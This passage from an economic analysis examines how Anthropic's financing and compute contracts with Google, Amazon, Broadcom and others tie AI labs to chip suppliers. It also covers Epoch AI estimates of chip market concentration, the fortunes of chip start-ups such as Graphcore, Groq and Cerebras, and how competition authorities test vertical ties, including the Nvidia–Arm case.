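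Ownership caps limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. Amazon and Google can each waive their own cap, so the caps do not protect Anthropic from either one taking a larger stake. The caps more likely benefit the investors, who may want to keep their stakes small enough to avoid closer scrutiny. Amazon already has more than 14% of the issued shares, so its cap is probably a percentage of a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Without the cap, Amazon would own 23.6%.

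These shares carry no vote, except where the law requires one. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Amazon and Google cannot vote out Anthropic's managers. Any influence they have comes from their contracts and their control over future money and chips.

Broadcom has a bigger part in Anthropic's finances than its $1.0 billion of shares would suggest. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU systems from it for five years, at a rent of about $125.2 billion before interest, and Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards that rent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic can never draw the loan as cash. When a quarter's rent falls due, it can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. Interest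 runs at 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. Rent of $100 that Anthropic put off for five years would grow to

$100 × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $156

At the 13% rate, it would grow to about $190. The notes can also convert into shares, so Broadcom may increase its ownership stake instead of collecting the debt.

Broadcom's loan to Anthropic is least useful in a crisis. Anthropic warned that some defaults could make much of the remaining rent due immediately while limiting its ability to pay with notes, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story. Google's revenue targets have a similar effect, because a lab that misses them probably needs the money most.

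Broadcom takes on risk too. In October 2026 Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to support the equipment's value up to the amount lent by those with the first claim on it. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for little, Broadcom would bear much of the loss. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Broadcom also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt owed by an earlier company that bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. Reuters expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, so each would be in serious trouble without the other.

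### Following one dollar

Suppose Google pays Anthropic $1 for new shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar on TPUs in Google's cloud. Google now has its dollar back as revenue, plus the shares. If providing the computing costs Google 60 cents, it has in effect bought a dollar's worth of Anthropic for 60 cents. Anthropic has a dollar's worth of computing and no new debt, and its other shareholders own slightly less of the company.

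Anthropic gets real computing capacity, which it can use to earn money from customers unconnected to Google. But because Google has paid for some of the demand for TPUs, it is hard to tell how much demand there would be without that money. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because if customers lost interest in Claude, Google would lose a buyer of computing and its Anthropic shares would lose value at the same time.

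Broadcom accepts notes instead of cash for rent that Anthropic owes, so Anthropic cannot use this loan to buy another company's chips. Money from Google is more flexible, because Anthropic could in principle spend it on Amazon's Trainium chips.

Supplier money covers only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend:

| Supplier | Financing agreed in 2026 | Anthropic's commitment | Share covered at most |
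|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $30 billion | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon | Up to $20 billion | $110.0 billion | 18% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | $125.2 billion | 34% |

The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, so the suppliers aren't simply paying themselves through these contracts. The suppliers' share is still large enough to affect who can compete. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom was having to follow Nvidia in using its own finances to sell chips. A start-up with a good accelerator can't lend a customer $42 billion, so it has to compete on the chip alone.

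### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It added that they could learn things about its business that would help them compete. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that any of the three has done this. But the theory of input foreclosure predicts that suppliers like these would be tempted to put their own needs first during a shortage.

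The same three companies also help Anthropic find customers, for a fee. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026).

Anthropic's main defence is software it spent years building, which assigns each job to whichever chip suits it best among Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says it runs all this capacity as "a single, fungible pool" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). It has also started Anthropic Direct, a programme to lease computing from partners who find the land and power and run the buildings. This lets it avoid the cloud companies, but the Broadcom lease is for TPUs, so Anthropic still relies on Google's designs.

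Anthropic's largest arrangements could all be running at once in 2028. The table shows their average yearly cost, with SpaceX counted at the full $3.1 billion a month.

| Supplier | Total | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early | Average per year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach | $16.5 billion | Mostly TPUs |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach | $11.0 billion | Mostly Trainium |
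| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity | $7.1 billion | Mostly Nvidia |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 | $37 billion | Nvidia |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion | After five years | No easy exit reported | $25 billion | TPUs |

About 74% of this yearly spending goes to companies that have their own AI models. Nvidia's GPUs account for about 46% of the spending, TPUs for 43% and Trainium for 11%. The five suppliers provide chips from three designers, all of which use TSMC to make them. These figures are rough because Anthropic may spend more than its minimums and may not keep SpaceX as a supplier for long. They also leave out AMD.

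Having several suppliers makes Anthropic safer than a lab with one. Google can't stop Claude from running by withholding TPUs, and it knows this when it sets a price. Anthropic can give each new order to the supplier with the best terms. It has much less bargaining power over spending it has already committed to, because it would owe Google the minimum even if it moved every job to Nvidia chips.

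Google's stake in Anthropic also gives it a reason not to harm the company. After the offering, the stake was worth about $147 billion, so a decision that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost Google almost $15 billion. But the stake gives Google less reason to compete hard against Claude, which is one reason competition authorities take an interest in such partnerships.

Anthropic is fairly independent of any one supplier but depends on a few rivals as a group, so it is most exposed when chips are short everywhere. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX would each have reason to serve their own models first, and Anthropic could suffer without any coordination among them. The expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter suggest that Anthropic could still buy extra capacity in 2026. In a deeper shortage, it would probably fall behind its suppliers' own labs, even if no supplier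 broke a contract.

### How AMD and Nvidia have tied themselves to labs

In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns them in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD's share price also has to reach rising targets, the last of them $600. At that price the whole warrant would be worth

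160 million × $600 = $96 billion

or $16 billion for each gigawatt. AMD's shares began trading at $515.21 on 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026), so the last target was still some way off.

AMD's warrant for OpenAI works like a volume discount paid in AMD shares. It rewards loyalty, as Intel's old payments to computer makers did, but AMD is much smaller than Nvidia in accelerators and OpenAI remains free to buy from others, so the warrant probably helps a challenger win a large customer. Only a company with valuable shares can offer this kind of discount.

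In a deal signed in July 2026, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to use up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD bought $2.5 billion of Anthropic's shares in November as part of this investment.

In September 2025, Nvidia announced its largest planned investment, up to $100 billion in OpenAI, to be made in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. This was a letter of intent, not a binding contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round.

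Nvidia did more to fulfill its smaller promise to Anthropic. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion, and some of that money arrived in a funding round the following February, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia then bought $10.0 billion of shares in November 2026. Cape Fear Advisors links this purchase to the original promise but says this is its own inference. If the February money was separate from this purchase, Nvidia has invested more than it promised.

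The November purchase gave Nvidia only about 0.9% of Anthropic. In the earlier example of a supplier deciding whether to refuse a rival lab, refusing was profitable only if the supplier owned more than 37.5% of a lab. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so withholding chips from either would hurt one of its own investments. Nvidia more likely invested to keep both labs buying its GPUs while they develop their own chips.

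### What the filings leave out

Anthropic blacked out the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's. American rules allow this for confidential details that a company considers unimportant to investors, but outsiders need these details to judge how dependent Anthropic is on its suppliers. Without prices, they can't tell whether Anthropic pays more than Google's other customers, or how far a supplier could raise prices before Anthropic would be better off leaving.

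Suppliers' filings fill few of the gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its partners had filed in 2026 and found 18 ties, only four of which both sides named. Broadcom named Anthropic in an April notice but called it "our customer" in a quarterly report. Alphabet referred only to "a private company". Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion that does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company CoreWeave mentioned their deal in its filings.

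Disclosed values can depend on which company reports them. At the end of September, Amazon valued its convertible loans to Anthropic at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same loans at $130.5 billion. The companies use different valuation methods, and nobody has fully explained the gap.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so there is no equally reliable source to compare with Anthropic's. A tracker in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. It lists most of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable but has no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's, which may be looser, or equally strict but unpublished. Because the tracker counts some deals at their upper limits and includes only announced contracts, it is a better guide to which labs sign the largest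 deals than to what they will spend.

Anthropic's terms are probably unusual in other ways. Anthropic could accept them because its revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and three cloud companies already sold its models. Google DeepMind gets its chips from its parent company, so it needs no such contracts. A small lab could not promise $100 billion, so suppliers would have less reason to finance it or to build capacity for it years ahead. It might avoid fixed bills like Anthropic's and still pay far more for each hour of computing.

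## Market data on who holds AI chips and who has entered

Anthropic's filings describe one lab's suppliers. Analysts have to estimate how the whole industry divides its computing power, because few companies publish how many accelerators they sell and almost none publish how many they hold. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, which tracks who sells the chips, who owns them and which labs use them.

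### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing. It splits this revenue between chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, later said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation it gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer than Huang's 3 million.

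Google does not publish TPU sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from Broadcom's AI chip revenue. It estimates how much of that revenue came from Google and divides by a chip price calculated from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on a number that Amazon disclosed for Trainium2, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

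Epoch AI then converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can do. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. This makes different chips easy to add up, but it leaves out memory and software. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A designer whose chips are especially good at running agents has a larger share of that capacity than the H100-equivalent figures suggest.

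### Nvidia's share

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia sold more than 13 million, or roughly two-thirds. In November 2026, *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. Both figures are rounded, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

Charting Epoch AI's data from 2022 would exaggerate the fall in Nvidia's share. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips from 2022, Google's from 2023 and everyone else's from 2024, so Nvidia's share starts at 100% even though Google had been using TPUs since 2015. Only the decline since 2024 reflects competition among all the designers in the data.

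The last quarter of 2025 is the latest for which a full breakdown by designer is easy to find. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the shipments, and the last column squares each share to work out the HHI:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
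| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

An HHI of 4,823 is far above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and close to what two equal-sized firms would produce. The HHI would be about 4,400 if Google had shipped 1.5 times as much as estimated, and about 5,300 if it had shipped two-thirds as much. The market is highly concentrated in either case.

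TPU shipments have risen quickly since then. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But the rest of the market is growing too. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace continued for the three quarters after the end of 2025, total sales would have reached

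4.5 million × 2.5^0.75 ≈ 9 million H100-equivalents

and Google's 2 million would be about 22% of them, almost the same share as before. The calculation leaves out any TPUs that MediaTek supplied, and one strong quarter may reflect the launch of a new chip. Still, a doubling in TPU shipments is weaker evidence of a shift away from Nvidia than it first appears.

### Why another source gives one firm 86%

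Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. He attributes the figure to analysts' estimates and does not explain what they counted.

Some market share estimates may have left out chips that designers keep or rent out through their own clouds. Without Google and Amazon, the table above totals 3,318,000 H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia has 89%. The HHI rises from 4,823 to about 8,020, even though no lab has lost a supplier.

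The analysts may also have measured market share in dollars rather than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, while Nvidia earned $111 billion from AI computing in only nine months of that year. Google's share of the two companies' total was therefore at most about 10% in dollars, compared with 25% of computing power in the last quarter. Google pays Broadcom roughly the cost of making a TPU plus Broadcom's margin, whereas Nvidia's price includes a gross margin of around 75%. Market share in dollars therefore partly reflects how much Nvidia can charge.

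The 86% figure was more realistic for a lab that wanted to buy accelerators outright in 2025, but the lower figure was closer for a lab willing to rent, because TPUs and Trainium were real alternatives. The case for leaving TPUs out has weakened since Google began selling them to outsiders. About $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments involve TPUs, according to Parekh. Governments may also want to know who controls the world's computing power, which figures that leave out captive chips don't show well.

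### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry often calls these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

Google is the largest owner of AI chips, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. The other four largest owners bought most of their computing power from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than any of the largest American owners, and their share was falling. The estimate for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

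Epoch AI estimates who bought Nvidia's chips mainly from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' investment spending, and attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft. It assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, including those that Anthropic rents. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design, which are far fewer.

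Custom chips explain some of the hyperscalers' lead. Five companies with 71% of 20 million H100-equivalents hold about 14.2 million. Without the 4 million in TPUs, they would hold

(14.2 − 4) / (20 − 4) ≈ 64%

So TPUs account for about seven percentage points of the 71%, and even that is probably an overestimate, because without TPUs Google would have bought more from Nvidia. An analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that a TPU shortage already forces Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs. Most of the hyperscalers' lead comes from how much they spend, whichever chips they buy.

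### Who uses them

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything, and Google and Meta use many of their chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading labs used at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Likely range | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
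| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Nvidia |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Nvidia |

The OpenAI figure is one of the more reliable ones because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have wanted to understate its rival's capacity, so Epoch AI allows a wider margin of error.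 The main uncertainty for DeepMind and Meta's lab is how much of their parent companies' computing they get.

DeepMind had about a third of the computing power that Google owned. That was probably no more than OpenAI had, though OpenAI owned hardly any chips, so Google's chip business had not given its own lab a clear lead. The five labs were also fairly evenly matched in computing power. The HHI among them is about 2,200, the level that four or five equal labs would produce, while chip design is as concentrated as a market with two equal firms.

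The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that a chip takes about three months to install, which leaves about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The labs therefore used about 38% of the total. The rest probably went to smaller AI developers, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and AI for images or biology. A new lab could in principle rent some of this remaining capacity.

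However, OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a scenario in which the two start with a combined 20% share and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and such growth would eventually require far more spending on chips than the industry can easily finance.

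### Foundries, packaging and memory

Custom chips pass through the same factories as Nvidia's. Akimitsu calculates an HHI for each stage on one scale. The table adds the chip designers' figure from above:

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models on one platform | 19% (one company) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
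| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Accelerator design, late 2025 | 66% (Nvidia) | 4,823 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest patterns | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

The memory figure matches shares of 57%, 22% and 21% for the three suppliers. Akimitsu leaves firms that his sources do not name out of the sum of squared shares, so the true HHIs can only be higher. The difference is small for packaging, where the HHI would be 8,200 even if one company did all the packaging that TSMC does not.

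Some of the other figures are less reliable. The numbers on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, and its users are probably more willing to change supplier than most. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, not just AI.

Akimitsu gives Taiwan's share of leading-edge foundry production, 92%, but not the shares of individual foundries. The designers' table allows a rough estimate for accelerators alone. If SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made Huawei's accelerators and TSMC made the rest, TSMC's share would be about 97% and the HHI about 9,430. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also says that one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. Most of TSMC's competitors had dropped out before labs began designing accelerators, so custom chips did not cause this concentration, but they do not reduce it.

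When custom chips spread demand, the harm may be smallest in memory, because a large customer can invite bids from all three suppliers. A lab has much less room to bargain over packaging. In the 2025 shortage, a lab that switched from Nvidia's chips to its own would still have joined the same queues for packaging and memory, with a smaller order than Nvidia's.

### Which chip companies got in

Google, Amazon and Huawei, three of the five designers in the late-2025 table, began making data-centre AI chips after 2014. Each already had a large business that could use the chips, so none needed outside customers for its first chips. Independent start-ups have had a much harder time.

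Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, was once Britain's best-known AI chip company. Microsoft invested in it and for a time offered its chips to cloud customers. In 2022 Graphcore lost about $205 million on revenue of $2.7 million. It gave up its Chinese business after the United States tightened its export rules. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in 2024, reportedly for around $600 million, less than the company had raised from investors. SoftBank also owns most of Arm and has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors.

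Customer foreclosure is a poor explanation for Graphcore's failure. When Microsoft dropped Graphcore, few labs had signed long contracts with chip suppliers, and Microsoft had not announced a chip of its own. Developers already had working software for Nvidia's GPUs and little reason to rewrite it for a small company's chip, even with Microsoft as a shareholder.

Groq, an American company founded the same year, lasted longer as a competitor. Its founder had been an engineer on Google's first TPU, and its inference chips were unusually fast at producing text. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, reportedly for $20 billion, and hired its founder and other senior staff. Groq had been worth $6.9 billion three months earlier. It kept its name and cloud service. Because the licence is not exclusive, other companies could in theory license the same design. In March 2026 Nvidia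 presented an inference chip based on Groq's technology.

The Groq deal is a clearer loss for competition than Graphcore's sale because the market leader ended up with a promising rival's engineers. Groq was too small for Epoch AI to track, so the deal would not have changed the HHI. The index is based on current market shares and does not account for rivals that might have grown.

Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, has remained independent by finding very large customers. When it first applied to list its shares in 2024, it disclosed that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 was also an investor, and a US security review of its stake delayed the listing. Cerebras withdrew the application in October 2025. In 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university together still provided 86% of its revenue.

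In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras over about three years, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. That averages more than $3 billion a year, compared with Cerebras's 2025 revenue of about $510 million. Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026, and its prospectus showed that OpenAI had lent it $1 billion and could earn shares by buying more computing. The tie helped a newcomer survive, but Cerebras would lose most of its expected sales if OpenAI came to prefer its own Jalapeño chip.

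Cerebras and Groq chips keep a model's data in memory on the processor itself, so they need neither high-bandwidth memory nor TSMC's CoWoS packaging. This was an advantage in 2025, when both were in short supply, and it may help explain why a lab with contracts at several larger suppliers still bought from Cerebras. Graphcore also relied on memory inside the processor, but it reached the market before the shortage, so the design did not give it the same advantage.

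Several other start-ups, including Tenstorrent, SambaNova, d-Matrix, Etched and MatX, were still independent at the start of 2026. Each had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but none sold enough chips to appear in Epoch AI's data. The Canadian start-up Untether AI closed in 2025, and AMD hired its engineers.

Cambricon, founded in Beijing in 2016, has been more successful than Graphcore at finding customers. At first it earned nearly all its revenue by licensing designs for Huawei's phone processors, then lost that business when Huawei developed its own. It later found buyers for data-centre accelerators, largely because American export rules limited what Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, and Epoch AI now tracks it. Nvidia's rivals have also begun to win over buyers in the wider market, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.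 Among merchant suppliers, AMD has gained the most, but it is not a new entrant.

### Which new labs reached the frontier

Of the five labs in Epoch AI's table, only xAI was founded in 2023 or later. Meta's lab has a new name but continues work that Meta had done for years. Several other new labs have attracted money or produced strong models:

| Lab | Founded | Chips | Investment from chip designers |
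|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Nvidia | Nvidia and AMD |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Nvidia, plus Huawei for some inference | None known by 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Probably mostly Nvidia | Alibaba, which designs some accelerators |
| Mistral | 2023 | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | TPUs | Google and Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Nvidia | Nvidia and AMD |

xAI grew fastest. It bought Nvidia's chips and built two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It did so with money from Elon Musk and outside investors, and its largest early funding came before Nvidia or AMD bought shares. But the site that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic is one of those two, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. So the one new lab that matched the others in scale now earns money by supplying a competitor.

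DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, trained the model behind its rise to fame on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The final training run cost about $5.6 million at market rental prices, excluding earlier research. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a later model on Huawei's chips, failed repeatedly and went back to Nvidia's, using Huawei's only for inference. Zhipu, an older Chinese lab, announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips, though such a model needs less computing power than a frontier language model.

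During 2025, after exports of Nvidia's H20 chip paused, Huawei became China's leading source of new AI computing power, measured by rated speed. This gives Chinese labs a second source of chips, though an inferior one for training. In the Epoch AI data that Akimitsu uses, Chinese organisations released 79 of 2025's 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, although Chinese companies owned only about a twentieth of the computing power. Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter in July 2026.

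These figures show that new developers of good models can still enter the market. The HHI for model releases by developer is only about 490, equivalent to about twenty equal firms. But the "frontier" category in this data includes many models behind the best, and a count of models gives a small lab's release as much weight as a large lab's. The HHI by nationality rose from 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

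None of the labs in the table started with its own chips. Most had a chip designer among their investors, and nearly all used Nvidia's GPUs, which anyone with enough money could buy. So new labs have usually entered through the merchant market, even though it is highly concentrated.

### Ties, money and scarcity

Ties between chip designers and labs do not explain all the concentration in the figures above, because frontier labs need enormous sums for computing with or without such ties. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, and OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Few investors can supply such amounts, which would limit the number of labs even if every chip came from a company with no stake in AI.

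Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the links among 25 companies in the AI supply chain. He found that the dominant companies at each stage had become so mostly by growing rather than by buying rivals. He tentatively suggested that labs formed partnerships with cloud companies mainly to secure enough computing power for large training runs, but he did not test this explanation against others. The study predates most of the largest contracts.

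In an interview described in 新智元's *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had not been in a position to invest billions in a new lab, as Google and Amazon did. He also said that he had failed to see how much money Anthropic needed, and that this was his mistake. On this account, Anthropic's need for capital led to its ties with Google and Amazon, and those ties determined which chips it used. That is plausible, though Huang also had reason to deny that Anthropic had simply preferred his competitors' chips.

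He went further and credited Anthropic with all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. Epoch AI's figures support this much better for Trainium than for TPUs. Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Anthropic probably used more than half of them. Trainium made up about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025, which leaves at most about 600,000 H100-equivalents for TPUs and Nvidia chips combined. Google owned almost 4 million H100-equivalents in TPUs, so Anthropic could have used at most about 15% of that capacity. Google built most of its TPU fleet for itself, but Anthropic's orders matter far more for TPU growth from 2026 onward.

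Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Such an increase hurts a small lab even if its supplier doesn't favour any other lab. The chip shortage also creates openings for chip designers that avoid the scarce parts, as Cerebras did.

Ties probably have their largest effect on how quickly the leading labs pull away from the rest. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The two labs together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The first gigawatt was financed with $35 billion, and at that rate the whole programme would cost about $700 billion. Lenders offered this because the labs' revenue was growing so fast,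 and the labs might have found other backers. A newer lab with a good model but no design partner has no comparable way to borrow. However, no lab with similar revenue has tried to grow without supplier financing, so the effect of the ties cannot be measured from these data.

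## What competition authorities and courts have found

Outside analysts can only estimate the effects of ties between chip suppliers and AI labs, but competition authorities can order companies to hand over contracts, emails and sales records. Several authorities have examined these ties since 2023, but none had blocked or undone one by early December 2026. The largest chip deal they have stopped was Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm.

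### How an authority tests a vertical tie

Under its 2008 guidelines, the European Commission judges a merger between companies at different stages of production by asking whether the merged company could shut out its rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether customers would be worse off as a result. British and American officials ask much the same questions.

A company's ability to shut out rivals by restricting an input depends on how much they need it and whether they can get it elsewhere. Officials look at market shares, other suppliers' spare capacity and the cost of switching. The Commission rarely objects if the merged company would have less than 30% of each market and the HHI, a measure of market concentration, would be below 2,000. On late-2025 figures for accelerators, Google's chip business would be under the share limit, with about 22%, but the market's HHI would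 be over the limit, at about 4,800. The American agencies' 2023 guidelines generally treat a share above 50% as a sign of monopoly power, and Nvidia had about 66%.

To judge whether a company has an incentive to withhold supply from rivals, officials compare the profit it would lose with the profit it would gain, using the companies' actual profit margins and evidence of how customers switch. They also read internal documents, which can show what managers expected to gain.

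To object to a merger, officials must expect it to raise prices, worsen products or reduce innovation, not just harm one rival. They also consider savings from the merger, such as the end of double marginalisation, where each company adds its own markup. A tie can therefore pass the test and still leave fewer companies in control of AI.

### Nvidia and Arm

Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Many of the companies that license Arm's designs compete with Nvidia. The FTC voted unanimously in December 2021 to challenge the deal, which the European and British authorities were already investigating (Rancour and Sunshine, *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm*, 2021).

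In 2021 the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion acquisition of Arm. An independent Arm earns money whenever a licensee sells a chip, so it benefits when any of them does well. Nvidia would also have earned money from its own competing chips, and the FTC argued that this would give the merged company "the means and incentive" to hold back rivals' new technology. It saw risks in the markets for driver-assistance systems, advanced networking cards for servers (FTC, 2021) and cloud computing (Vanian, 2021). The FTC also worried that Nvidia would see the confidential plans that licensees share with Arm.

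A made-up example shows why the incentive was strong. Suppose Arm earns a $20 royalty on a rival's server processor, and Nvidia would earn $2,000 by selling one of its own. By the withholding condition, harming the rival is profitable if more than 1% (20/2,000) of its lost customers move to Nvidia. A supplier that earns $15,000 on each accelerator has far more to lose by refusing a sale.

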